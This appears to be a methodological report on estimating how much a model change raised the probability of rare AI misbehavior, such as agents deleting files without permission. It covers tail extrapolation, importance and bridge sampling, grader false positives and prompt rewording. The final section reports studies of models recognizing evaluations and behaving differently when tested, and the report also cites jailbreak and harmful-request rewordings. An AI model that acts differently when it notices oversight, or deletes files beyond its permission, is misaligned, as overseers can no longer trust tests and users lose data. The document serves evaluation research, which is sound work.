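The rewordings show that a single prompt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B had a risk ratio of 28,000 compared with Phi-4 on one request, but on the most harmful of that request's 25 rewordings, the probabilities were 0.0014 for Llama and 0.0015 for Phi-4, a ratio of about 1. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seemed the safest of the three, had a probability of 0.14, about 100 times as high. None of the rewordings was an attempted jailbreak.

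### Noise from the ten highest scores

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of a Gumbel-tail forecast into parts, one of which is noise from the ten scores that determine the line. This noise would remain even if the true tail were straight, because the highest score among 1,000 queries isn't exactly the score that 1 query in 1,000 exceeds.

This noise is large. If the tail in the worked example is perfectly straight and an investigator uses 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 20,000, the forecast would typically be wrong by about a factor of ten, according to Schwarzer and Niekum's formulas. Some of that error comes from which queries the deployment happens to contain, but most of it comes from the fit.

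The fit also biases forecasts upward, and the bias grows with the distance of the forecast. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test set, the average forecast equals the expected worst query of a deployment 4.6 times as large as that one. Jones and colleagues likewise found that their forecasts were too high more often than too low, increasingly so over longer distances. Schwarzer and Niekum derive simple corrections that remove the bias for a straight tail, but the random error remains.

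Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to 900 times the size of the test set, because checking larger ones would require millions of queries. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a day of 100 million conversations means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. By the same formula, the average forecast would then match the expected worst query of a deployment about 40 times larger than the real one.

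Fitting the line to more than ten scores reduces the noise but brings in less extreme queries, which may follow a different trend.

### Curved tails and missing kinds of prompt

The remaining error depends on the model and its prompts. The forecast is too low if the scores rise faster than a straight line as queries become rarer, and too high if they level off. Two models' tails can bend in opposite directions, and the errors in p1 and p0 would then compound instead of canceling.

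A more serious problem arises when the worst failures come from a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If this kind makes up a share ε of all prompts, the chance that it is absent from m test queries but present among N deployment queries is:

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

For the model that always deletes files on 20 prompts in every million, there is a 98% chance that a test set of 1,000 prompts contains none of those prompts and a deployment of a million contains at least one. The investigator would then fit the line only to prompts on which the model never deletes anything. A better way of fitting the line can't solve this if the scores of common prompts contain no information about the rare ones.

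Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such errors on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, the public collection of chats. They counted a response as misbehavior if it began with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using test sets of 44 prompts. For all eleven, the typical forecast at the model's worst deployment size was too low, by factors of 5 to 246. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had the smallest error of the eleven and the 27-billion-parameter model had the largest, but error didn't consistently rise or fall with model size in either family tested.

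These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Jones and colleagues used at least 100 queries and Schwarzer and Niekum report the worst deployment size for each model. In a related analysis of one small model, the average forecast was still too low with 1,000 test prompts but nearly right with 5,000. For a risk ratio, how much the errors vary between models is more worrying than their direction, because one model's forecast can be far more wrong than another's on the same kind of prompt.

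The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this with a game in which a model must not reveal a password. When they drew test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and deployment prompts from the other types, the average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two prompt distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures but have very different worst queries, since about two dangerous prompts per deployment are enough to create the difference.

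A developer can meet this assumption better after an incident than before a release, because it can draw test queries from the deployment's logs. Replaying those conversations with both models would measure the more common failures without extrapolation.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, and a version that barely changes the model cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. A developer could use this training before release, but it can't help explain an incident that has already happened, because the retrained model is no longer the one that caused it.

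### Variety among prompts

Another objection, from Pernice and Aranguri, is that each point on the line comes from a different prompt, so the trend may describe how much the prompts in a dataset vary in riskiness more than it describes the model's behavior in any one situation.

Research on repeated attempts at the same prompts supports this reading. If a model has a fixed chance of success on a prompt, the chance that k attempts all fail falls exponentially with k. But when averaged over many prompts, the chance of failure often follows a power law, which declines much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the power law to the spread of success rates across prompts, in particular to prompts with very low rates. Llama 3 8B had no such resistant prompts, since attackers could, within their budget, jailbreak it on every prompt, and its average chance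 of failure fell faster than any power law. A smooth trend on one model therefore may not hold on another, even with the same prompts.

A risk ratio over all conversations should reflect the variety among prompts, since p1 and p0 are averages over prompts. But this makes the forecast depend on the prompts in the test set. In the tests on harmful requests, one Claude model generated almost all of the prompts from a single set of instructions, and real users' prompts could give a different slope for each of the two models in the ratio. The line also can't replace a separate estimate for the prompt that preceded an incident, because it shows how many prompts reach a given risk but not which ones.

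## Turning two uncertain estimates into one ratio

An investigator who has estimated p1 and p0 can divide them to get a risk ratio. However, model-based estimates of rare events are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the errors in p1 and p0 can compound or cancel.

### How the errors combine

Let e1 and e0 be the log errors of the estimates of p1 and p0. The log error of the ratio is then e1 − e0, and its variance is:

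Var(e1 − e0) = Var(e1) + Var(e0) − 2·Cov(e1, e0)

The covariance, Cov(e1, e0), is positive if the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together, and zero if their errors are independent.

In tests of Iterative Unalignment on GPT-2 Small, about 95% of estimates for the rarest events were within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the true probability. If p1 and p0 are both this uncertain, and their errors are independent and roughly normal, their ratio is uncertain by √(1.2² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50).

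An estimated ratio of 10 then has a 95% interval from 0.2 to 500, so the investigator can't tell it from 1. An estimated ratio of 1,000 has an interval from 20 to 50,000, which implies an attributable fraction of at least 0.95. The interval excludes a doubling of the risk only if the estimated ratio exceeds 100. To measure the ratio of 20 in the file-deletion example to within a factor of two, the investigator would need both probability estimates to be within a factor of 1.6.

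The larger error accounts for most of the total. If the investigator estimates p1 to within a factor of two by direct counting, and p0 remains uncertain by a factor of 16, the uncertainty of the ratio falls from a factor of 50 to 17. Knowing p1 exactly would only reduce it to 16, so further effort should go into p0.

Even an unbiased estimate of p0 can give a biased ratio. Suppose a method returns 0.1 times the true p0 half the time and 1.9 times the true p0 the other half. Its estimates are correct on average, but a true risk ratio of 20 comes out as either 200 or 10.5, with an average of 105.

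### When a shared error cancels

If both estimates are too high by the same factor, the ratio is still correct. The table shows how the correlation between the log errors affects the ratio's uncertainty when each estimate is uncertain by 1.2 orders of magnitude.

| Correlation | Uncertainty of the ratio | 95% interval for an estimated ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | factor of 120 | 0.08 to 1,200 |
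| 0 | factor of 50 | 0.2 to 500 |
| 0.5 | factor of 16 | 0.6 to 160 |
| 0.9 | factor of 3.4 | 2.9 to 34 |
| 0.99 | factor of 1.5 | 6.8 to 15 |

Cancellation matters most for the activation methods, because nearly all of their error is systematic. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, random variation between repeated runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the log error. Averaging many runs would therefore hardly improve a ratio, which would be accurate only if the method made about the same error on both models.

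There are two reasons to doubt that it would. One is that Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimates the probabilities of the rarest events most, and p0 is smaller than p1 whenever the suspected cause raises the risk. If the method overestimated p1 by a factor of 3 and p0 by a factor of 10, a true ratio of 20 would be estimated as 6.

The error also depends on the model. Parulekar and Liu tested activation splitting on the hexadecimal prompts, using the loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally. The average loss was 35 on the 1-layer model, 273 on the 2-layer model and 134 on the 4-layer model.

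An investigator can check whether the errors cancel by applying the method to a related behavior that is common enough to count in both models, such as renaming files without permission. If the estimated ratio matches the counted one, the errors cancel for that behavior, though they may not for a behavior with a probability of 1 in a million.

### Shared prompts and random seeds

Two models can share their random draws as well as their prompts. One standard way to sample a token is to add random noise to every token's logit and pick the highest total. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) gives both models the same noise, which in practice means running them with the same random seed. Identical models then write identical answers, and similar models often agree. This takes no extra computation, but the basic form of the method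 requires both models to have the same vocabulary.

On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, sharing the noise reduced the number of samples needed to compare two models by up to 75%. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect it to help most when the models are similar, such as when one is a fine-tuned version of the other. But they measured differences in accuracy rather than ratios of rare-event probabilities.

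For a ratio, the possible saving is easy to work out. Let p11 be the probability that both models misbehave on the same prompt with the same seed. With n runs per model:

squared standard error of ln(p1/p0) ≈ (1/n) · [1/p1 + 1/p0 − 2·p11/(p1·p0)]

Since p11 can't be larger than p0, using shared seeds saves the investigator at most 2/(r + 1) of the runs, where r is the risk ratio. The maximum is 10% for a ratio of 20, 67% for a ratio of 2 and 95% for a ratio of 1.1. Shared seeds are therefore most useful for showing that a suspected cause made little difference.

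Long answers reduce the saving further. Once the two models pick different tokens, they continue from different texts, and the shared noise no longer keeps their answers the same. If they disagree on 1% of tokens, 63% of answer pairs have diverged by the 100th token.

Sharing seeds doesn't change p1 or p0, but it can change the conclusion about a single incident. On the prompt where the new model deletes files in 50% of runs and its predecessor in 40%, the risk ratio is 1.25 with or without shared seeds. Independent draws gave a 60% chance that the predecessor would not have deleted the files. Suppose instead that the models share their noise and that a single choice between two tokens determines whether the files are deleted. The new model then deletes files in every run in which the predecessor does, so the chance falls to 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 20%.

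### Which errors create blame and which hide it

The table shows how a tenfold error in one of the two estimates distorts a risk ratio whose true value is 20 (an attributable fraction of 0.95).

| Error | Estimated ratio | Estimated fraction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 too high | 200 | 0.995 | Exaggerates the cause |
| p1 too low | 2 | 0.5 | Hides much of the cause |
| p0 too high | 2 | 0.5 | Hides much of the cause |
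| p0 too low | 200 | 0.995 | Exaggerates the cause |
| p0 estimated as zero | infinite | 1 | Makes the cause look necessary |

Estimates of zero are especially dangerous for the baseline probability, p0, which is the smaller of the two when the cause is real. A prompt search may find a few of the new model's triggers and none of the old model's. A p0 of zero in the risk ratio would then make any suspected cause seem to explain every incident, giving false certainty about blame. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* similarly treats an estimate of zero as an infinite log error, because it may falsely reassure people about a risk.

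An estimator that is cautious for a safety audit is therefore not cautious for attribution. For audits of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest a loss that penalizes underestimates and gives an event 10 to 100 times as much weight if it is ten times rarer. An investigator who used this loss to choose an estimator would probably get one that overestimates p0, which could clear a model that caused the harm.

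To attribute misbehavior to a cause cautiously, an investigator should divide a low estimate of p1 by a high estimate of p0. To rule the cause out cautiously, they should divide a high estimate of p1 by a low estimate of p0. Using the 95% limits of both estimates protects against errors in opposite directions, but it makes the ratio much less precise. If each limit is a factor of 16 from its estimate, the ratio changes by a factor of 250 instead of 50.

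### Estimating the ratio without sampling the baseline

An investigator can also estimate the ratio directly. Take a fixed prompt, and let P1(y) and P0(y) be the probabilities that the factual and baseline models write the output y. Then p0 is the sum of P0(y) over all misbehaving outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by P1(y) gives:

p0 = Σ P1(y) · [P0(y)/P1(y)]

The sum of P1(y) over the same outputs is p1. Dividing both sides by p1 turns the right-hand side into an average:

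p0/p1 = average of P0(y)/P1(y) over the factual model's misbehaviors

The same formula holds for a whole prompt distribution, because each prompt is equally likely under both conditions and its probability cancels. Subtracting the average from 1 gives the attributable fraction.

This is importance sampling with the new model as the proposal. The investigator needs a representative sample of the new model's misbehaviors but doesn't need to know how often they occur. The old model only has to process each recorded text once to calculate the text's probability, and doesn't have to generate anything.

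For example, suppose the new model deleted files in five recorded runs, and the old model's probability of writing the same text was 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1 times the new model's. The average is 0.05, so the risk ratio is 20 and the attributable fraction is 0.95. With 20 deletions, and a standard deviation of these values about equal to their average, the standard error would be about 22%. If we instead estimated the risk ratio by counting deletions, and found 20 by the new model and 1 by the old one, the standard error would be about a factor of 2.8.

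Long outputs quickly reduce this advantage, as they do for any importance weight. Suppose the old and new models are equally likely to delete files but differ at every token the way the original model and the proposal do in the two-word example. From 20 outputs that delete files, each 1,000 tokens long, an investigator would typically estimate a risk ratio of about 6, although the true ratio is 1.

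### When the old model misbehaves differently

The method can fail even on short outputs. Suppose there are two ways to delete a file, and the developer has mostly removed the old model's tendency to use one but introduced a tendency to use the other.

| Way of deleting | New model | Old model | P0/P1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | 10^-4 | 10^-6 | 0.01 |
| Python script | 10^-9 | 10^-5 | 10,000 |
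| Either | 1.00001 × 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 0.11 |

The true risk ratio is 1/0.11 ≈ 9. Only about 1 in 100,000 of the new model's deletions uses a script, so an investigator who collects 1,000 deletions has a 99% chance of seeing only shell commands, each with a P0/P1 of 0.01. The investigator would then report a risk ratio of 100. Because every value is the same, the estimated standard error would be zero and the effective sample size would be the full 1,000. If one of the 1,000 deletions did use a script, the average P0/P1 would jump to about 10. The estimated risk ratio would then be about 0.1, as if the new model had made deletions ten times rarer.

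The new model formally qualifies as a proposal because 10^-9 is more than zero, but this helps only if the sample includes hundreds of thousands of deletions. If the software discards unlikely tokens before sampling, the new model's probability of writing the script may be exactly zero, and then no sample would be large enough.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025) ran into the same problem in *Causal Judge Evaluation* when they used one model's logged answers to evaluate another. They tested five system configurations on 4,961 real prompts. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80%, but the resulting estimates still picked the better of two configurations only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge picked the better one 94% of the time.

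Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure to poor coverage. Only 19% to 49% of the logged answers resembled the other configurations' typical answers, below the 70% minimum they recommend. The token probabilities they calculated were also so unreliable that the unstabilized effective sample size was just 26% even for a copy of the same model, where every importance weight should be exactly 1. An investigator should therefore first test the method on two copies of one model, where the correct risk ratio is 1.

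Coverage is even worse for agents. *The Replay Gap* (2026) notes that the model behind a set of agent logs gives probabilities close to zero to most of the actions another model would take. *OTROPE* (2026) avoids calculating the probabilities of whole answers, partly because those probabilities get close to zero for long outputs.

### Bridge sampling

An investigator can cover the kinds of misbehavior both models produce by collecting examples from each. Statisticians have a well-developed method for combining the two sets of examples. If we set P1(y) to zero for every harmless output, the remaining values sum to p1 instead of 1. Statisticians call such a sum a normalizing constant. The other model's probability of misbehaving is also a normalizing constant, so the risk ratio is a ratio of two normalizing constants. Physicists and statisticians have estimated such ratios since the 1970s.

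Charles Bennett published the method in 1976. According to *Estimating Ratios of Normalizing Constants Using Linked Importance Sampling*, Meng and Wong rediscovered it in 1996 and named it bridge sampling. No one appears to have used it to compare how often two language models misbehave, so its application here is derived but untested.

For almost any positive function h(y):

p1/p0 = [average of P1(y)·h(y) over the baseline model's misbehaviors] / [average of P0(y)·h(y) over the factual model's misbehaviors]

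Setting h(y) = 1/P1(y) gives the direct method above, which uses only the factual model's misbehaviors. Setting h(y) = 1/P0(y) uses only the baseline model's. Meng and Wong found the function that minimizes the error, which *Estimation of ratios of normalizing constants using stochastic approximation* (2024) gives in a general form. With equally many misbehaviors from each model, it becomes:

h(y) = 1/(P1(y) + r·P0(y))

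Here r is the risk ratio the investigator is trying to estimate, so they start with a guess, calculate the ratio, put the result back into the formula as r and repeat until it stops changing. With this h, no single output can dominate either average, because P1(y)·h(y) is never above 1 and P0(y)·h(y) is never above 1/r.

To see how this helps, suppose the new model has also started deleting files through a backup tool. It does this with a probability of 10^-4, and the old model does it with a probability of 10^-9. The true risk ratio is now about 18. The investigator has 100 deletions from each model. About 50 of the new model's deletions use the shell command and about 50 use the backup tool, while about 9 of the old model's use the shell command and about 91 use the script.

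| Deletions used | Estimated risk ratio |
|---|---|
| The new model's only | 200 |
| The old model's only | 9 |
| Both, with bridge sampling | 18 |

Bridge sampling gives the right answer by using the one deletion method that both models share. The new model is 100 times as likely as the old one to delete with a shell command. Shell commands account for 50% of the new model's deletions and 9% of the old model's, so the risk ratio is 100 × 0.09/0.5 = 18. The standard error is about a third of this estimate because only nine of the old model's sampled deletions used a shell command.

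Collecting 100 deletions from the old model by direct sampling would take about 9 million runs. An investigator who had done that for both models could just divide the two rates. Bridge sampling is useful when someone has typical examples of each model's misbehavior but doesn't know how often it occurs. Dorman and colleagues' chains of rewritten answers could supply such examples. Incident reports could too, but only if people reported all kinds of misbehavior equally and used both models for the same tasks.

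The method still needs some overlap between the models. *Estimating Ratios of Normalizing Constants Using Linked Importance Sampling* explains that with enough samples the estimate converges to the right answer as long as both distributions give positive probability to some common region. This is a much weaker condition than ordinary importance sampling requires. But *Importance sampling schemes for evidence approximation in mixture models* (2013) notes that the variance can be infinite if that region is too small. Two models that both delete files with shell commands may overlap very little, because they write different text before the command.

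Statisticians have two main remedies for a lack of overlap. *Warp Bridge Sampling* (2016) describes transforming the samples so that the two distributions overlap more, which is easier with numbers than with text. The other remedy is to insert intermediate distributions and multiply the ratios between neighbors. Gelman and Meng showed in 1998 that bridge sampling with infinitely many intermediate distributions becomes path sampling, as *Monte Carlo Approximation of Bayes Factors via Mixing with Surrogate Distributions* (2019) recounts. For two language models with the same vocabulary, the intermediate distributions could come from blending the models' logits. Each blend would need its own sample of misbehaviors, and blending would help only if misbehaviors overlapped between neighbors all the way from one model to the other.

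Dorman and colleagues combine their chains with a version of Bennett's method that handles many distributions at once, though only for a single model. An investigator comparing two models could pool misbehavior-prone versions of both and weight every sample using its probability under the whole pool. If half the samples came from each model's proposal, no weight could be more than twice what it would be with either proposal alone. Both estimates would also use the same samples, so some of their random errors might cancel.

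### Limits on the ratio

Even when there are too few misbehaviors to estimate the risk ratio, the probabilities P1(y) and P0(y) can give an upper bound on it. The risk ratio can't exceed the largest value of P1(y)/P0(y) among the misbehaving outputs. For example, if a change makes no output more than three times as likely, it can't make misbehavior more than three times as likely, however the grader defines misbehavior.

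Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, derive such a limit for a system that writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward score. If a single answer is a misbehavior with probability p0, the chosen answer is one with a probability of at most:

1 − (1 − p0)^N

The chosen answer can be a misbehavior only if at least one of the N candidates is. For rare events, this limits the probability of misbehavior to almost exactly N·p0. If a company introduces this selection with N = 10 and the system later deletes someone's files, the selection step has a risk ratio of at most 10 and an attributable fraction of at most 0.9.

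An experiment in the same paper is the closest published application to misbehavior. Kulynych and Asoodeh compared the open model Llama-3.1-8B on its original software with versions of it that ran on faster software or were compressed. They sampled answers of up to 512 tokens from the original version and calculated how likely each altered version was to write them. To calculate an upper limit on an altered version's rate of harmful answers, they assumed the worst case, in which the harmful answers are the ones whose probability rose most.

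When only the software changed, the limits on one benchmark were within 5 percentage points of the original rate of harmful answers, but the limits for the compressed versions were loose. A margin of a few percentage points is useful when a model complies with a large share of harmful requests, but with a baseline rate of 1 in a million, it would allow a risk ratio in the tens of thousands.

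## Grader errors, prompt mix and models that recognize tests

More runs reduce the random error in p1 and p0, but they don't reduce some other errors. The grader may mislabel outputs, the tested prompts may differ from what users send, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

### How false positives shrink the ratio

A grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of real misbehaviors that it flags. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If the misbehavior has probability p, then:

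measured rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f

When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so the grader adds nearly its whole false positive rate to the measured rate. Suppose p1 is 10^-4 and p0 is 10^-6, and a grader catches every real case but flags 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs. The measured rates are about 2 × 10^-4 and 1.01 × 10^-4, so the measured risk ratio is about 2 when the true ratio is 100. The table shows the same calculation for other false positive rates.

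| False positive rate | Measured ratio | Measured attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 10^-6 | 50 | 0.98 |
| 10^-5 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 10^-4 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 10^-3 | 1.1 | 0.09 |

Missed misbehaviors distort the ratio of two models' rates less than false positives do. If a grader has no false positives but misses half of each model's misbehaviors, both measured rates are halved and the ratio is still correct.

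*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels content that may break the rules. If 0.1% of views involve a violation and the false positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false positives. Pinterest's team therefore writes its grader's instructions mainly to reduce false positives.

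Few graders have false positive rates close to what an investigator would need. In one audit of a mental health chatbot, the grader wrongly flagged 5 of 594 harmless conversations, or 0.8%. Some graders do much better on ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 2.2 of every 100,000 replies. That figure includes any false positives, so the grader's false positive rate was probably not much higher. But even a false positive rate of 2.2 in 100,000 would be 22 times a baseline of 1 in a million.

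Importance sampling estimates how often the grader flags an output, so its estimate includes false positives. It can also make them harder to notice. With a p0 of 10^-6 and a false positive rate of 10^-4, about 99% of flagged outputs are harmless. A search that learns from flagged outputs would mostly learn to find the grader's mistakes.

### Correcting the measured rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, it just solves the equation above for p:

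p = (measured rate − f)/(s − f)

If the grader has the same error rates on both models, s − f cancels in the ratio. With m1 and m0 as the measured rates:

p1/p0 = (m1 − f)/(m0 − f)

In the example, this gives the correct ratio of 100 only if f is known almost exactly. If the estimate of f is 1% too low, the ratio comes out as 50. If it is 1% too high, p0 comes out as zero and the ratio is infinite, and at 2% too high, p0 is negative.

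Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to model graders and give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected estimate. For common outcomes, the correction needs few human labels. In one of their examples, about 200 are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

When p is tiny and the grader is accurate, however, the formula implies that M human-labeled harmless outputs leave a standard error of at least √(f/M), even with unlimited runs. To reduce this error to half of p0 in the example, people would have to label 400 million harmless outputs. Without a grader, they could get the same precision by labeling 4 million of the old model's outputs and counting the misbehaviors.

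Newer methods use the labels more carefully. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, resamples the human labels along with the test results, so its intervals include uncertainty about the grader. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together and restricts the error rates to plausible ranges. This introduces some bias but reduces mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping outputs by the grader's confidence as well raises the reduction to up to about 30%, which is still far too small to replace hundreds of millions of labels.

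Dobi and colleagues report a measured rate without correction unless the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of it. For a baseline of 1 in a million, leaving the rate uncorrected would require a false positive rate below 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, confirming this would take 30 million harmless outputs with no false flags.

### When the grader is less accurate on one model

The correction for a ratio also assumes that the grader makes the same errors in both conditions. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares agents' answers with and without memory. A person checked the verdicts of the grader, Claude Sonnet 3.5, on 855 pairs of answers. The grader wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe answers without memory (4.5%) and 112 of 678 with memory (17%).

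These counts allow a direct test of the correction, with memory as the suspected cause.

| Method | Unsafe with memory | Unsafe without memory | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 177 | 83 | 2.1 |
| Grader's labels | 287 | 114 | 2.5 |
| Grader's labels, both corrected with the error rates found without memory | 274 | 83 | 3.3 |

The correction made the ratio less accurate because it removed too few false positives from the condition with memory. For rare events, a difference in false positive rates can make two models appear to differ when they don't. If a grader wrongly flags 2 in 10,000 of the new model's outputs and 1 in 10,000 of the old model's, the measured ratio is 2 even if neither model misbehaves.

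Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where a grader ranked two models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, the open model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the grader judged Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

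A grader's false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless outputs it grades. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs that detect when an attacker has taken control of an agent. One of them flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs, 22% of runs in which an attack had failed, and 39% of harmless runs that were hard to classify. A new model could likewise cause more false alarms if it asked more often for permission to delete files, even if it never deleted any. Investigators should therefore estimate the grader's error rates separately for each model, on a random sample of the outputs they are measuring.

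### Reviewing flagged outputs

People can check just the flagged outputs. With the rates in the first example, a million runs of each model would produce about 200 flags for the new model and 101 for the old one. Reviewers would read these 301 outputs and confirm about 100 from the new model and 1 from the old one, which gives the correct ratio apart from sampling error.

The reviewers have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 3% of the false flags, they would count 103 misbehaviors by the new model and 4 by the old one, for a ratio of 26. An error rate of 3% is plausible, since clinicians disagreed on 11 of 343 conversations (about 3%) in the audit of the mental health chatbot in *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026).

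Reviewing flagged outputs also doesn't reveal the misbehaviors that the grader missed. Stamatis and colleagues, several of whom work for the chatbot's developer, looked for conversations in which a user at risk of suicide or self-harm received no crisis resources. Clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations from a sample of 20,000 and confirmed three such failures.

To look for missed cases, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the grader's verdicts. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and the grader had flagged all of them, plus the five harmless conversations mentioned above. But with only six cases, its sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The clinicians found no failures among the 600, but the overall failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, about 33 times the rate of confirmed failures.

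If the grader misses the same share of both models' misbehaviors, the ratio is unaffected. If it catches 90% of the new model's and 45% of the old model's, the ratio doubles. A difference like this could easily arise when the grader relies on the models' written reasoning, since one model may state its intentions less clearly than the other.

Sometimes an automated check flags nothing even though defects are present. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. A language model graded the conversations, and its notes often described such problems, but the check did not use those notes and relied only on crashes and a few fixed rules. When a check flags nothing, there are no flagged conversations to review and no measured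 rate to correct.

### Rewording the same request

The second source of lasting error is the prompts. Angell and colleagues generated 25 rewordings of each harmful request, and these often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For example, they reworded a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes as a question about how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread".

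| Wording | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-7B | Ratio, Qwen to Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.3 × 10^-7 | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 215 |
| Reworded | 0.19 | 0.45 | 2.4 |

Angell and colleagues confirmed by direct sampling that wording matters. They took 100 requests and sampled 100 answers to each original and to its most harmful rewording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen.

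An investigator can make the risk ratio depend less on the exact wording by averaging each model's probability over many rewordings before dividing. The riskiest wordings will dominate this average. Even if Phi-4 never complied with the other 24 rewordings of the request about xenophobia, its average over all 25 would be 0.0076, about 8,000 times its probability on the original.

### Different users and changing habits

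The ratio over all conversations depends on what users ask for. Suppose a new model deletes files 20 times as often as the old one when helping programmers, but half as often when editing office documents:

- Programming: 100 deletions per million conversations with the old model and 2,000 with the new one.
- Office documents: 1,000 per million with the old model and 500 with the new one.

Of the old model's conversations, 0.1% involve programming and 1% involve office documents. The new model attracts more programmers, so programming and office documents each make up 1% of its conversations.

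| Conversations replayed | Old model, per million | New model, per million | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old model's | 10.1 | 7 | 0.7 |
| The new model's | 11 | 25 | 2.3 |

Both ratios are correct, since the new model is safer than the old one for the old model's users but more dangerous for its own users. Comparing the two models' logs would give 25/10.1 ≈ 2.5, because that ratio also includes the change in users.

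A new model may also change users' habits. OpenAI expects any release to change what people ask for, especially if they adapt to new abilities. Suppose 1% of conversations gave the old model access to files, and users trust the new model enough to raise this to 3%. If the old model deletes files in 100 of every million conversations with access and the new one in 2,000, total deletions rise from 1 to 60 per million conversations. Replaying the same prompts with both models would give a ratio of 20, and the remaining factor of 3 comes from users' new habits.

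Whether to count that factor depends on the question. If the release led the same people to give more access, 60 describes its full effect. If the extra conversations came from people who switched from a rival product, those people might have lost files there too, so the baseline would have to include the rival's rate of deletions.

### Models that recognize tests

Models may also behave differently when they notice that someone is testing them. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 in real use, in replays of its own conversations and in traditional evaluations. They measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test and how often it considered the oversight process more generally. They also had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify conversations and measured how often it called them tests.

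| Setting | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a test | Reasoning considers oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 27% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The first measure shows that a model can identify tests when asked, but not that it does so unprompted during a task. The classifier relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly involved students' assignments and people informally trying out the model.

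The recognition rate also differs between tests and between models. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 44% of runs of one sabotage test and in none of the runs of several others. Another grader found such statements in 10.3 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 in real use, and in 2.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4.

Recognition biases a risk ratio if it is more common in one model than in the other. Let a1 and a0 be the shares of tests that the new and old models recognize. If both models behave perfectly whenever they recognize a test and normally otherwise, then:

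measured ratio = (p1/p0) × (1 − a1)/(1 − a0)

If the true ratio were 20 and the new model recognized 95% of tests while the old one recognized 5%, the measured ratio would be about 1. If the recognition rates were swapped, it would be 380.

The same formula shows how much recognition is needed to explain a result. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, the risk ratio for Mythos 5 compared with Opus 5 was 60. If Mythos 5 never recognized the test, Opus 5 would have to recognize about 98% of the exercises for recognition to explain the whole difference, and about 97% to bring the true ratio down to 2. Anthropic's later models did recognize these exercises more often, but a model can recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

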